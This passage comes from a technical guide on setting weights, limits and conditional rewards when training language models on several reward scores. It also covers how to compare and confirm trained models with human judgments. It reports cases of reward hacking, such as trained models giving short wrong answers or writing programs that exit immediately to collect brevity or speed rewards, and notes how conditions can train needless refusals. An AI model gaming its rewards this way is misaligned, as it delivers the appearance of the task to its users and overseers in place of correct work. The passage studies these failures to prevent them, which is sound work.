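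At β = 0.1, the step size from the table makes the multiplier λ jump between 0 and 2.5 indefinitely, so the policy alternates between ignoring harm and focusing almost entirely on reducing it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update meant to make the final policy converge. Its reward keeps fixed weights on the dimensions that people are willing to trade off and puts multipliers only on those with limits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the multiplier a maximum. If λ reaches that maximum while the policy still violates the constraint, either the maximum is too low or the policy can't satisfy the constraint.

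With one constraint, a developer can find the multiplier with less compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the fact that, for any λ, the ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by help − λ × harm, so the developer only has to search for λ. They can sample responses from the starting model, reweight them for several values of λ, and take the smallest value that meets the limit. Like the earlier reweighting check, this fails when β is so small that a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

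A paper can use a Lagrangian without enforcing a limit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one with multipliers fixed in advance, and acknowledges that this doesn't solve a constrained problem. Fixed multipliers are ordinary weights, so the problem of how to choose them remains.

### What the threshold means

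To set a constraint, the human evaluation set has to show how much harm is acceptable, instead of how to trade harm against other dimensions. Comparisons can't show this, because the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers label each response as harmful or harmless, and counted it as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Their harm model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between harmful and harmless, which scores zero. A positive score then means that a response is probably harmful, whatever the prompt.

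A limit on the average harm score still lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. If 99 responses score −3 and one scores +10, the average is −2.87, which meets a limit of zero even though one response may be catastrophic. Dai and colleagues add a term d to the average to make the limit stricter, but this only moves the threshold. It is better to score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, because the average is then the share of harmful responses. Different severities need separate limits, because otherwise a mild offence counts as much as a severe one.

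### Limits on the reward models themselves

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to prevent overoptimisation of any single score. They found that the correlation between the reward models strongly affects the point at which each one stops tracking quality, so a developer can't safely locate that point by training on one score alone. They constrained training to keep every score within its useful range, and the Lagrange multipliers acted as weights that changed during the run.

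*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a later re-implementation, first trains a policy on the reward model with no KL penalty and tracks its quality with a more trusted "gold" model. The reward-model score at which that quality starts to fall becomes the target for a second run, which stays as close as possible to the starting model while reaching that score. Holding a score at a target requires a multiplier that can turn negative and push the score back down when it is too high.

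The method needs a trusted measure of quality. The original experiments used rule-based rewards, which are simpler than scores for harm or honesty. People could provide the measure by comparing checkpoints from one run with the starting model. But with 100 judgments per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so these comparisons would locate the turning point only roughly. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that looks for the turning points during a single run, which takes less compute but still needs the measure of quality.

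### Rewards that pay only on a condition

A constraint limits an average over many responses. A conditional reward works inside each response: one dimension pays only if a more important one is satisfied. Liu and colleagues write it as

rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, otherwise 0

where rₗ is the more important score. Brevity is a natural candidate, because a short wrong answer has little value.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weighted sum can fail. Suppose a policy can either try to solve a problem, succeeding with probability ρ, or give a short guess that always earns the brevity reward but is never right. Trying earns ρ times the correctness weight on average, and guessing earns the brevity weight. With equal weights, guessing earns more unless every attempt succeeds. If the policy solves 30% of the problems it tries, correctness needs more than 3.3 times the weight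 of brevity. If it solves 5%, correctness needs more than 20 times the weight. No moderate ratio suits both cases, and a ratio that works for a strong model can fail for a weaker one.

In experiments with Qwen and Llama models, lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse in correctness but did not prevent it. One trained model gave a wrong answer of eight tokens to a problem about remainders, while a model trained on correctness alone gave a correct answer of 205 tokens. Another model wrote programs that exited immediately, which earned a reward for speed. Methods that used constraints or normalised each reward separately also lost much of their correctness, so replacing a weight with a constraint does not guarantee that a model will stay correct.

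Giving the easier reward only for correct answers worked much better than summing the rewards. With Qwen3-4B and a brevity reward, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts was 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the sum. Responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues choose the most important reward automatically, by training briefly on each and taking the one that changes the policy least. In all their tests, that was correctness. The method seems a poor way to rank helpfulness against honesty, though, because how far a reward moves a policy doesn't measure how much people value that reward.

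### Where lower weights failed and a condition worked

Liu and colleagues tested the same idea in the study that introduced GDPO. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to learn. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight, expecting training to favour correctness.

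Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers to AIME, a difficult maths competition, that exceeded the length limit. The share changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The next experiment restored the weight to 1 and gave the length reward only to correct answers.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
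|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always pays | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length pays if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always pays | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length pays if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition gave accuracy priority over length, as intended. Accuracy rose, and the policy broke the length limit more often. GDPO's 4.6-point gain on AIME amounts to only between one and two problems, because the set has 30. On the other four maths benchmarks, GDPO's accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

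The difference probably comes from problems that the policy always gets wrong. The sampled answers to these problems differ only in length, and in that case GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight. The condition removes the length reward from all these answers, so the policy is no longer rewarded for giving up quickly. With the condition in place, the length weight worked as intended, and lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

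*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The agent's reward added a correctness score to a bonus for grounding answers in retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right. By about step 1,000, the reward had reached 0.50, while exact-match accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum response length.

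His solution multiplies all the behavioural terms by F × σ(F), where F is the correctness score from 0 to 1 and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. The advantage of a smooth gate is that partly correct answers earn partial credit. He argues for it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter for GRPO, which uses only the values of rewards.

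This is one engineer's account of his own runs, and his evidence for the gate is weaker than the account suggests. When he tested the gate directly, the ungated sum did worse but did not collapse. He also reports two evaluations of one later model that differ by 7.7 points, for reasons he couldn't determine. That difference is larger than the drop in accuracy that indicated the failure.

### How conditions go wrong

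A condition gives no signal where the policy never meets it. Verma warns that gating on correctness fails when almost every answer is wrong. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), which trains a driving model that can consult tools, gives a bonus for citing memory only on correct answers. But it gives some reward for using a tool even when the answer is wrong, because otherwise the policy would get no encouragement to use tools on the questions where it needs them. *CONCUR* (2026) uses a softer rule. When the main score is below one half, the secondary score can't exceed it, so a program that passes 30% of its tests gets at most 0.3 for brevity.

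The zero in the formula can also cause problems. If helpfulness counts only when a response is safe, and an unsafe response gets 0, a safe response with a helpfulness score of −2 gets a lower reward than an unsafe one. The reward for failing the condition has to be lower than any reward a passing response can get. Penalties have a related problem, because Verma's gate turns them off for wrong answers, so a policy that is going to fail anyway can repeat its searches without being penalized.

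A condition still involves a trade-off between help and the risk of harm. Suppose a safe, useful answer gets a reward of 1, a refusal gets 0 and a harmful answer gets −1. If a certain kind of answer is harmful in a share q of cases, its average reward is 1 − 2q, so the policy learns to give it whenever q is below 50%. To make refusal better whenever q is above 1%, the reward for a harmful answer has to be −99. The developer has to choose this penalty, which determines how much risk of harm is acceptable in exchange for help.

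Classification errors also do more damage under a condition than under a weight. When a harm score wrongly flags a safe answer, a weight removes some of the answer's reward, while a condition removes all its reward for helpfulness. A condition based on the small harmlessness models that misclassified most safe questions as dangerous would train the policy to refuse those questions.

### Matching demonstrations instead of choosing a weight

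If people can write good answers more easily than they can state a trade-off, the answers themselves can set the balance. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward a policy for matching the score of a human demonstration instead of maximising the score. For each dimension, the reward is

−(score of the response − score of the demonstration)²

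The test used summaries of Reddit posts, with one score for quality and another for length. For comparison, a search over length weights found that 0.005 came closest to the demonstrations.

| Summaries | Quality score | Length in tokens | Difference from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0 |
| Matching, quality only | 4.17 | 138 | 0.76 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weight | 4.68 | 50 | 0.30 |
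| Matching, quality and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.30 |

The last column adds up the differences in four ratings from a language model. Rita and colleagues got as close to the demonstrations as the tuned weight did, without having to search for a weight. Matching the demonstrations also removes the incentive to push a score to extremes, which reduces overoptimisation.

But the method still uses weights, because Rita and colleagues standardise the squared differences and add them equally. This hardly mattered in their test, where the policy could match both scores. If a policy can't match the demonstrations on both help and harm avoidance, the equal weights determine which one it sacrifices. The formula also penalises a response for being more honest than the demonstration, and it copies any bias in the demonstrators' scores. Every training prompt needs a demonstration, which rules out the full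 method for someone with only 200 demonstrations. Those 200 could still help to choose a threshold, for instance by showing how answers that experts consider acceptable score on harm.

### Choosing with a few hundred judgments

The earlier check of the weighted sum used pairs on which the fitted weights predict an even split. To see whether a limit would fit better, a developer can add pairs with differences three times as large in the same ratio, such as (+3, −3) as well as (+1, −1). If the exchange rate between the dimensions is constant, raters should split evenly on both sizes. With 100 independent judgments of each size, a gap of more than about 14 percentage points between the two splits is evidence that the rate is not constant. If raters reject a response more often as its loss on one dimension grows, a limit on that loss will describe their view better than any weight.

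A similar test works for conditions. The developer can show raters 100 pairs of correct answers that differ in length, and 100 pairs of wrong answers with the same differences in length. If raters choose the shorter answer in 70 of the correct pairs and 52 of the wrong pairs, brevity matters mainly when the answer is right, and it makes sense to reward brevity only on the condition that the answer is correct. The developer should also check that the starting model meets the condition on a reasonable share of prompts, and that people agree with the automatic check that enforces it.

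A threshold suits a problem that occurs often enough to measure with the evaluation set. If people label 20 of 200 responses unacceptable, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%, which is precise enough to check a limit of 20%. But 200 responses are too few to check a limit of 1%, because a policy with a true rate of 3% would produce five or fewer bad responses nearly half the time, and a policy with a true rate of 1% would do so almost always. An automatic grader can check thousands more responses, but it can't verify a limit of 0.1% if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

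Acceptability labels may be easier to collect than exchange rates when experts see few differences between answers. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they judged. Such pairs reveal little about how much correctness is worth, but the experts could still label each answer acceptable or unacceptable.

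For severe and rare harms, the bound from a few hundred ordinary responses is too loose to set any of the three. The people responsible have to choose the limit on other grounds and test it with prompts designed to provoke the harm. They can still use the human set to weight the remaining dimensions, but should fit those weights only on pairs in which both responses respect the limit. Otherwise the raters' objections to severe harm, which the limit already covers, will raise the weight on harm avoidance, and training will penalize mildly risky answers too heavily.

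## Comparing trained models and confirming the choice

A developer chooses weights, a limit or a condition using human judgments of responses written before training, so the trained policy still needs its own test.

### Why a good fit can train a poor model

Suppose the honesty reward model overrates answers with invented references by four points, and these answers score the same as others on every other dimension. The starting model gives such an answer once in 10,000 responses. A human evaluation set of 200 pairs contains 400 responses, so it has about a 4% chance of including one. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of these answers by exp(4w/β), where w is the weight on honesty.

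| Honesty weight | Share of answers with invented references, β = 1 | Share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 0.03% | 94% |

The evaluation set would give the developer no reason to think a weight of 0.30 is riskier than one of 0.20. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general point that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee a good policy, because the reward also has to be reliable on the responses that training steers the policy toward.

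Research on single reward models supports this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it was only 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that weakens any correlation.

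*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark scores helped identify poor reward models, but that policies trained with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 were about equally good. Agreement with human choices is therefore a reasonable way to reject bad weights, but it doesn't reliably rank the remaining ones.

### Experiments with combined rewards

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) compared fitted weights with equal weights after training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write peer reviews of scientific papers, using nine scores. Eight measured how much of a review consisted of content such as criticism, examples and suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measured the overlap in wording between the review and the paper.

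The weights were fitted to people's votes between pairs of reviews. Voters could declare a tie, and weights could not be negative. The version that best predicted held-out votes gave METEOR 8.67 of the nine points of weight. The suggestions score got 0.16, the combined importance and relevance score got 0.11, and the other six scores got the minimum of 0.01 each.

METEOR's weight is large partly because its values are small. It reached only about 0.1 in training, while the easiest score reached 0.8. But even at 0.1, METEOR adds 0.87 to the reward, while a score with the minimum weight can add at most 0.01.

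Each model scored higher than the other on the reward it was trained on, so the rewards couldn't show which weights were better. In the researchers' qualitative analysis, the equal-weight model wrote the more substantive reviews. A likely explanation is that good reviews in the original votes discussed the paper closely and so shared its vocabulary, but once overlap became the target, a model could raise it without giving better criticism. Taechoyotin and Acuna note that a perfect METEOR score would require an excessively long review. One qualitative comparison on one task can't show how common this failure is, but cross-validation on the votes had not revealed it.

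Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of optimisation on combined scores more directly in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts unlike those used to train its reward models, then scored its responses with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. They also selected the best of up to 405 responses from the untrained policy.

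| Reward | Gold score during training | Gold score when selecting the best of n |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for quality and length | Fell | Rose slightly |
| One score, with added text-generation training | Rose | Fell as n grew |
| Average of a general score and several attribute scores | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with a single general score |

Adding attribute scores helped in training, but the weak attribute model limited how well selection worked. Two of the three rewards raised the gold score under one method and lowered it under the other, so using one method as a shortcut to predict results under the other is risky. The gold model is also imperfect and may share errors with the rewards it was used to check.

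### Choosing candidates

With steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible sets of weights for two dimensions, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Few developers can train that many policies, and testing more candidates also makes a mediocre one more likely to win by luck. A sensible shortlist has about five: equal weights, the fitted weights, the weights stated by the people responsible, and one or two from the ends of the plausible range. Candidates that rank nearly all responses the same way can share one training run.

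A coarse grid usually loses little total reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for varying degrees of risk aversion. The loss at a setting between grid points is at most the training error on the grid plus 2Lh, where h is the grid spacing and L limits how fast the achievable value can change. Total reward behaves similarly when the reward weights vary, but the separate scores for help and harm avoidance can still jump between neighbouring points, as they did in the three-policy example. If two neighbouring points produce very different models, the developer should add a point between them.

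### Cheap stand-ins for full training

Several methods approximate the results of training on a new set of weights. The table gives their cost for five candidates and three dimensions.

| Method | Policies to train | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 5 | One response |
| Best of n | 0 | n responses |
| Interpolating parameters | 3 | One response |
| Combining probabilities | 3 | One response, but three models run at every step |
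| One policy conditioned on the weights | 1 | One response |

Best-of-n selection is the simplest. The developer samples n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest weighted total. Different weights can use the same samples. The main problem is that selection is a much weaker form of optimisation than most training. The KL divergence it produces is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is only 1.8 for n = 16. Take two equally weighted scores with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5. At β = 1, the ideal policy has a KL divergence of 0.125, and picking the better of two responses already exceeds that. At β = 0.1, it is 12.5, and best-of-n would need about 730,000 responses to match it. Selection from 16 responses would almost never turn up the invented references in the earlier example, although training could make them the usual answer.

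Interpolation goes further from the starting model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training one policy per reward, all from the same starting model, and averaging their parameters with the weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

After three training runs, the developer can produce a model for any weights almost immediately. The paper reports that this gives Pareto-optimal results, meaning no available alternative is better on one reward without being worse on another.

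Later evidence is less favourable. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, note that linearly combining parameters can fail at intermediate weights such as 0.5 and 0.5, because changes that help one objective can interfere with those for another. Developers often care most about these intermediate weights. Policies trained on a single reward are also extreme. If the harm-avoidance policy has learned to refuse nearly everything, averaging its parameters with those of a helpful policy may not produce the careful, useful answers that training on both scores would have rewarded.

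A closer match in theory is to combine the policies' probabilities. With ideal training, the policy for a weighted sum gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^w₁ × (π₂/π₀)^w₂

where π₀ is the starting model and π₁ and π₂ are the single-reward policies. Suppose the starting model gives a response 10% of the time, the help policy 20% and the harm-avoidance policy 5%. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is 10% × 2^0.75 × 0.5^0.25, or about 14% before rescaling.

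*PoEM* applies this formula to each token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, which is an approximation because the formula is exact only for whole responses. In tests on small models, *PoEM* recovered most of the reward gained by training on the combined reward, and its errors were often no larger than the difference between two training runs. But some training methods, including GRPO, discard the reward's overall size. The changes from the single-reward policies then partly cancel when combined, and the predicted policy stays too close to the starting model unless the developer scales the changes up.

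Li, Du and colleagues found that their method gave better trade-offs than both interpolation and a method that combines probabilities, at every set of weights they tried. They used full training as the upper bound. They measured the trade-offs mainly with reward models, so the comparison gives little evidence about which method best predicts human preferences.

A policy conditioned on the weights needs only one training run. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) draw random weights for each prompt and put them at the start of the prompt. The policy gives two responses, and training makes the one with the higher weighted score more likely. After training, a developer can change the weights in the prompt to see how the policy behaves. Their method gave better trade-offs than the methods they compared it with on two benchmarks.

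The weakness is that one policy has to learn every balance. Li, Du and colleagues report that such a policy often does worse at a given set of weights than one trained for those weights. It may also do better at weights that came up more often in training. If the random draws cluster near equal weights, as in one of the configurations Gupta and colleagues describe, a comparison could favour equal weights for that reason alone. The policy may also respond too little to the weights in its prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that feeding their setting directly into the model's parameters controlled the model's behaviour more reliably than stating it in words.

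*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train a separate policy for each candidate using about a third of the computing resources of reinforcement learning. The method trains directly on preference pairs, and it matched or beat reinforcement learning in tests on safety and long answers. But it learns from a fixed set of responses and never samples from the policy during training, so it may not reveal errors that a policy would find by exploring.

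These methods are better for rejecting poor candidates than for choosing the best one. If one candidate is clearly worse under two different stand-ins, the developer can drop it. The remaining two or three need full training with the algorithm, β and number of steps planned for the final model.

### Delaying the choice of weights

Best-of-n can also be the final system. The developer leaves the weights out of training, generates several responses to each user's prompt, and applies the weights when choosing which one to show. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses when this is better than training on a fixed set of weights.

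The two responses from the first section illustrate his argument. Under weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, response B beat A by 0.1. If the starting model gives both equally often, a policy trained on those weights with β = 0.01 gives B about 22,000 times as often as A. Suppose the developer then adopts weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which favour A by 0.2. The trained policy still gives B on almost every such prompt and scores 0.2 lower than it would with A, while a system that has both responses available can switch to A at once. Gans proves that delayed weighting does better whenever the weights may change, different weights favour different responses, and β is small enough.

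The proof assumes that the system can choose from every response the starting model might give, but a real system can choose from only n. If the totals are normally distributed, the best of 16 averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. In the example with two equally weighted scores, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 gains five standard deviations, although much of such a large gain could come from exploiting errors.

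Gans accepts that training the weights into the model is better when they are stable and the reward is accurate, or when generating many responses is too slow or expensive. If a developer has to train them in, he recommends a stronger KL penalty, which limits both the damage from later changes to the weights and how much the model exploits errors in the reward. His results are theoretical, and he did not test them on a language model.

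Delayed weighting is attractive as a temporary measure when the evaluation set is small. People can compare the responses selected under different weights, and the developer can correct a bad choice of weights the same day. A compromise is to train lightly on the weights that nobody disputes and handle the contested part of the trade-off when selecting responses.

### Having people compare the finalists

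The finalists should answer the same new prompts, and raters should compare the responses without knowing which model wrote each one. Comparing two finalists directly is more efficient than comparing each with the starting model. With 100 direct comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points. If raters instead compare each finalist with the starting model 100 times, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 7 points when the errors are independent.

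The finalists should also have similar KL divergences from the starting model. Otherwise a model could win because training changed it more, and the developer would wrongly credit its reward weights. If the divergences differ a lot, the developer can compare earlier checkpoints or retrain with an adjusted β.

The prompts have to resemble those the policy will face in use. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on deliberately biased rewards, such as ones that favoured self-praising responses. After a certain point, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased version of it stalled or fell. The affected models got worse at the kind of task they had trained on, but some declined little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. The divergence began at widely different points across runs, so a finalist that looks best halfway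 through training may not be best at the end.

Raters should give an overall preference, and either the same raters on a separate pass or different raters should judge each dimension. The overall preference decides between the models, and the separate judgments show the dimensions on which the winner is worse. A model can win 55% of ordinary comparisons by being slightly more helpful on nearly all prompts while being much less careful on a few medical questions. A second set of prompts, chosen because the dimensions conflict on them, helps to find such cases, but its results should be reported separately.

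### Chance winners

Suppose ten trained models are all exactly as good as a baseline, and raters compare each one with the baseline 100 times. Each win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The largest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the highest of the ten win rates will average about 58%. There is a 25% chance that at least one model reaches 60%.

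| Equally good models | Average win rate of the apparent best, 100 comparisons each | 400 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 58% | 54% |
| 20 | 59% | 55% |

If the models answer the same prompts, their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best of ten would appear to win 55% of comparisons instead of 58%.

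Picking the apparent best model is still worthwhile when the models really differ. Suppose ten models have true win rates with a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%, and each is evaluated on 100 comparisons. The highest observed win rate will be about 59% on average, but that model's true win rate will average about 52%. Choosing it gains the developer about two points, but reporting the win rate used to choose it would overstate the gain as about nine.

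### Confirming the winner

Once the choice of model is final, the developer needs a confirmation set of new judgments, used only once, to measure how good the chosen model is. A model trained with equal weights is the natural baseline, because comparing against it shows whether tuning the weights helped.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how large an advantage the developer wants to detect. For a true win rate p, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% when

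n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 70% | 47 |

These counts assume independent comparisons with no ties. If raters call 20% of pairs a tie, the developer needs about 975 pairs to get 780 preferences. If each prompt gets four judgments whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs about 1,490 judgments instead of 780. Using 780 prompts with one judgment each is more efficient.

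Many developers can't collect that many comparisons. With 200, a true win rate of 55% would produce a significant result only 29% of the time, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the weights don't matter. A confidence interval is more informative. If the model trained with the chosen weights wins 110 of 200 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate is about 48% to 62%. The developer can't claim an improvement over equal weights, but can say that the model is unlikely to be much worse. That may be enough to keep the chosen weights if a written policy or stated priority supports them. If the only reason for them was a statistical fit to a small dataset, equal weights are easier to defend.

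The confirmation also compares only two particular models, so the developer still needs repeated training runs to attribute the difference to the weights.

### Reusing the same judgments

Judgments used to fit the weights or choose the winner give too favourable an estimate of the result. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted an AI judge's prompt on 15 cases until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of them, but agreement on the full set of 54 was 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. The same could happen to a developer who tunes an AI judge on the human evaluation set and then uses it to pick the best policy.

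A developer can't use the old votes to compare trained models, because new responses need new judgments. Reuse usually happens in less obvious ways. The developer might report the comparisons that selected the winner as confirmation, keep changing the weights until a model does well on the same 50 prompts, or test the runner-up after the winner fails confirmation. In the last case, if the two tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is almost 10%.

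In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution called the reusable holdout. The analyst can access the held-out data only through an algorithm, which answers each question on both the fitting data and the held-out data and compares the results. If they agree within a randomly varied tolerance, the algorithm returns the fitting-data answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The analyst can ask a great many questions, even ones based on earlier answers, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

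This algorithm works best with large datasets, and its demonstration used 10,000 held-out examples. With 200 human judgments, an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The tolerance would have to be larger than that, so the algorithm would miss the differences of a few points that usually separate good weights. It also works only for questions about stored data, such as how well another set of weights predicts the old choices. For most developers, it is simpler to keep the confirmation prompts hidden until the choice is final and to record every use of them.

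Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends grouping related questions when calculating standard errors, analysing per-question differences when two models answer the same questions, and calculating the required sample size in advance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 that the usual normal approximation makes confidence intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. They recommend Bayesian intervals or formulas better suited to small samples.

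The choice of interval formula matters most for results on one topic or dimension. If a model wins all 20 comparisons about medication, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the weighted total for any response and judge how much evidence supports the weights. That requires:

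- The exact version of each reward model, what a higher score means, the fixed standard deviations, and any further scaling by the training algorithm.
- The number of judgments, prompts and raters, how the developer chose the pairs, who the raters were, what instructions they received and how often they agreed.
- The fitted weights before and after any shrinkage, sign constraint or manual change, with intervals from resampling whole prompts.
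- Every candidate that the developer trained, including the failures, with its β and KL divergence. A reader who sees only the winner can't allow for chance.
- The result of training with equal weights under the same conditions.
- Human judgments on each dimension as well as overall, with separate results for ordinary and conflict-heavy prompts.
- The confirmation result, whatever it was, with its interval, the sample size planned in advance and the number of times anyone had used the set before.

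### When to refit

After replacing a reward model, the developer has to refit the weights to the old human judgments, but good agreement with those judgments isn't enough to approve the new weights. *RewardBench 2* found that policies did much worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used to train the policy. Changing the policy's base model or training prompts is therefore also a reason to compare trained policies again.

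A new user population requires new judgments. For example, people who use a model for legal work may accept less risk of a false claim than people who use it to write stories. If the new sample is small, the new weights can be shrunk toward the old ones. Confirming the choice also requires judgments from the new population.

Longer training is a less obvious reason to recheck the weights, because neither the scores nor the raters have changed, but it increases the risk of overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining the reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, although each round helps less than the one before. Before extending a run, a developer should sample responses from the current policy, have people judge new conflict pairs made from them, and check whether the old weights still predict the choices. If they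 don't, the developer should check the reward models before changing the weights, because new weights can only reduce the influence of a score that no longer measures the intended quality.

If only β changes, the developer can keep the same exchange rates but needs a new comparison and a new confirmation set before relying on the old result.
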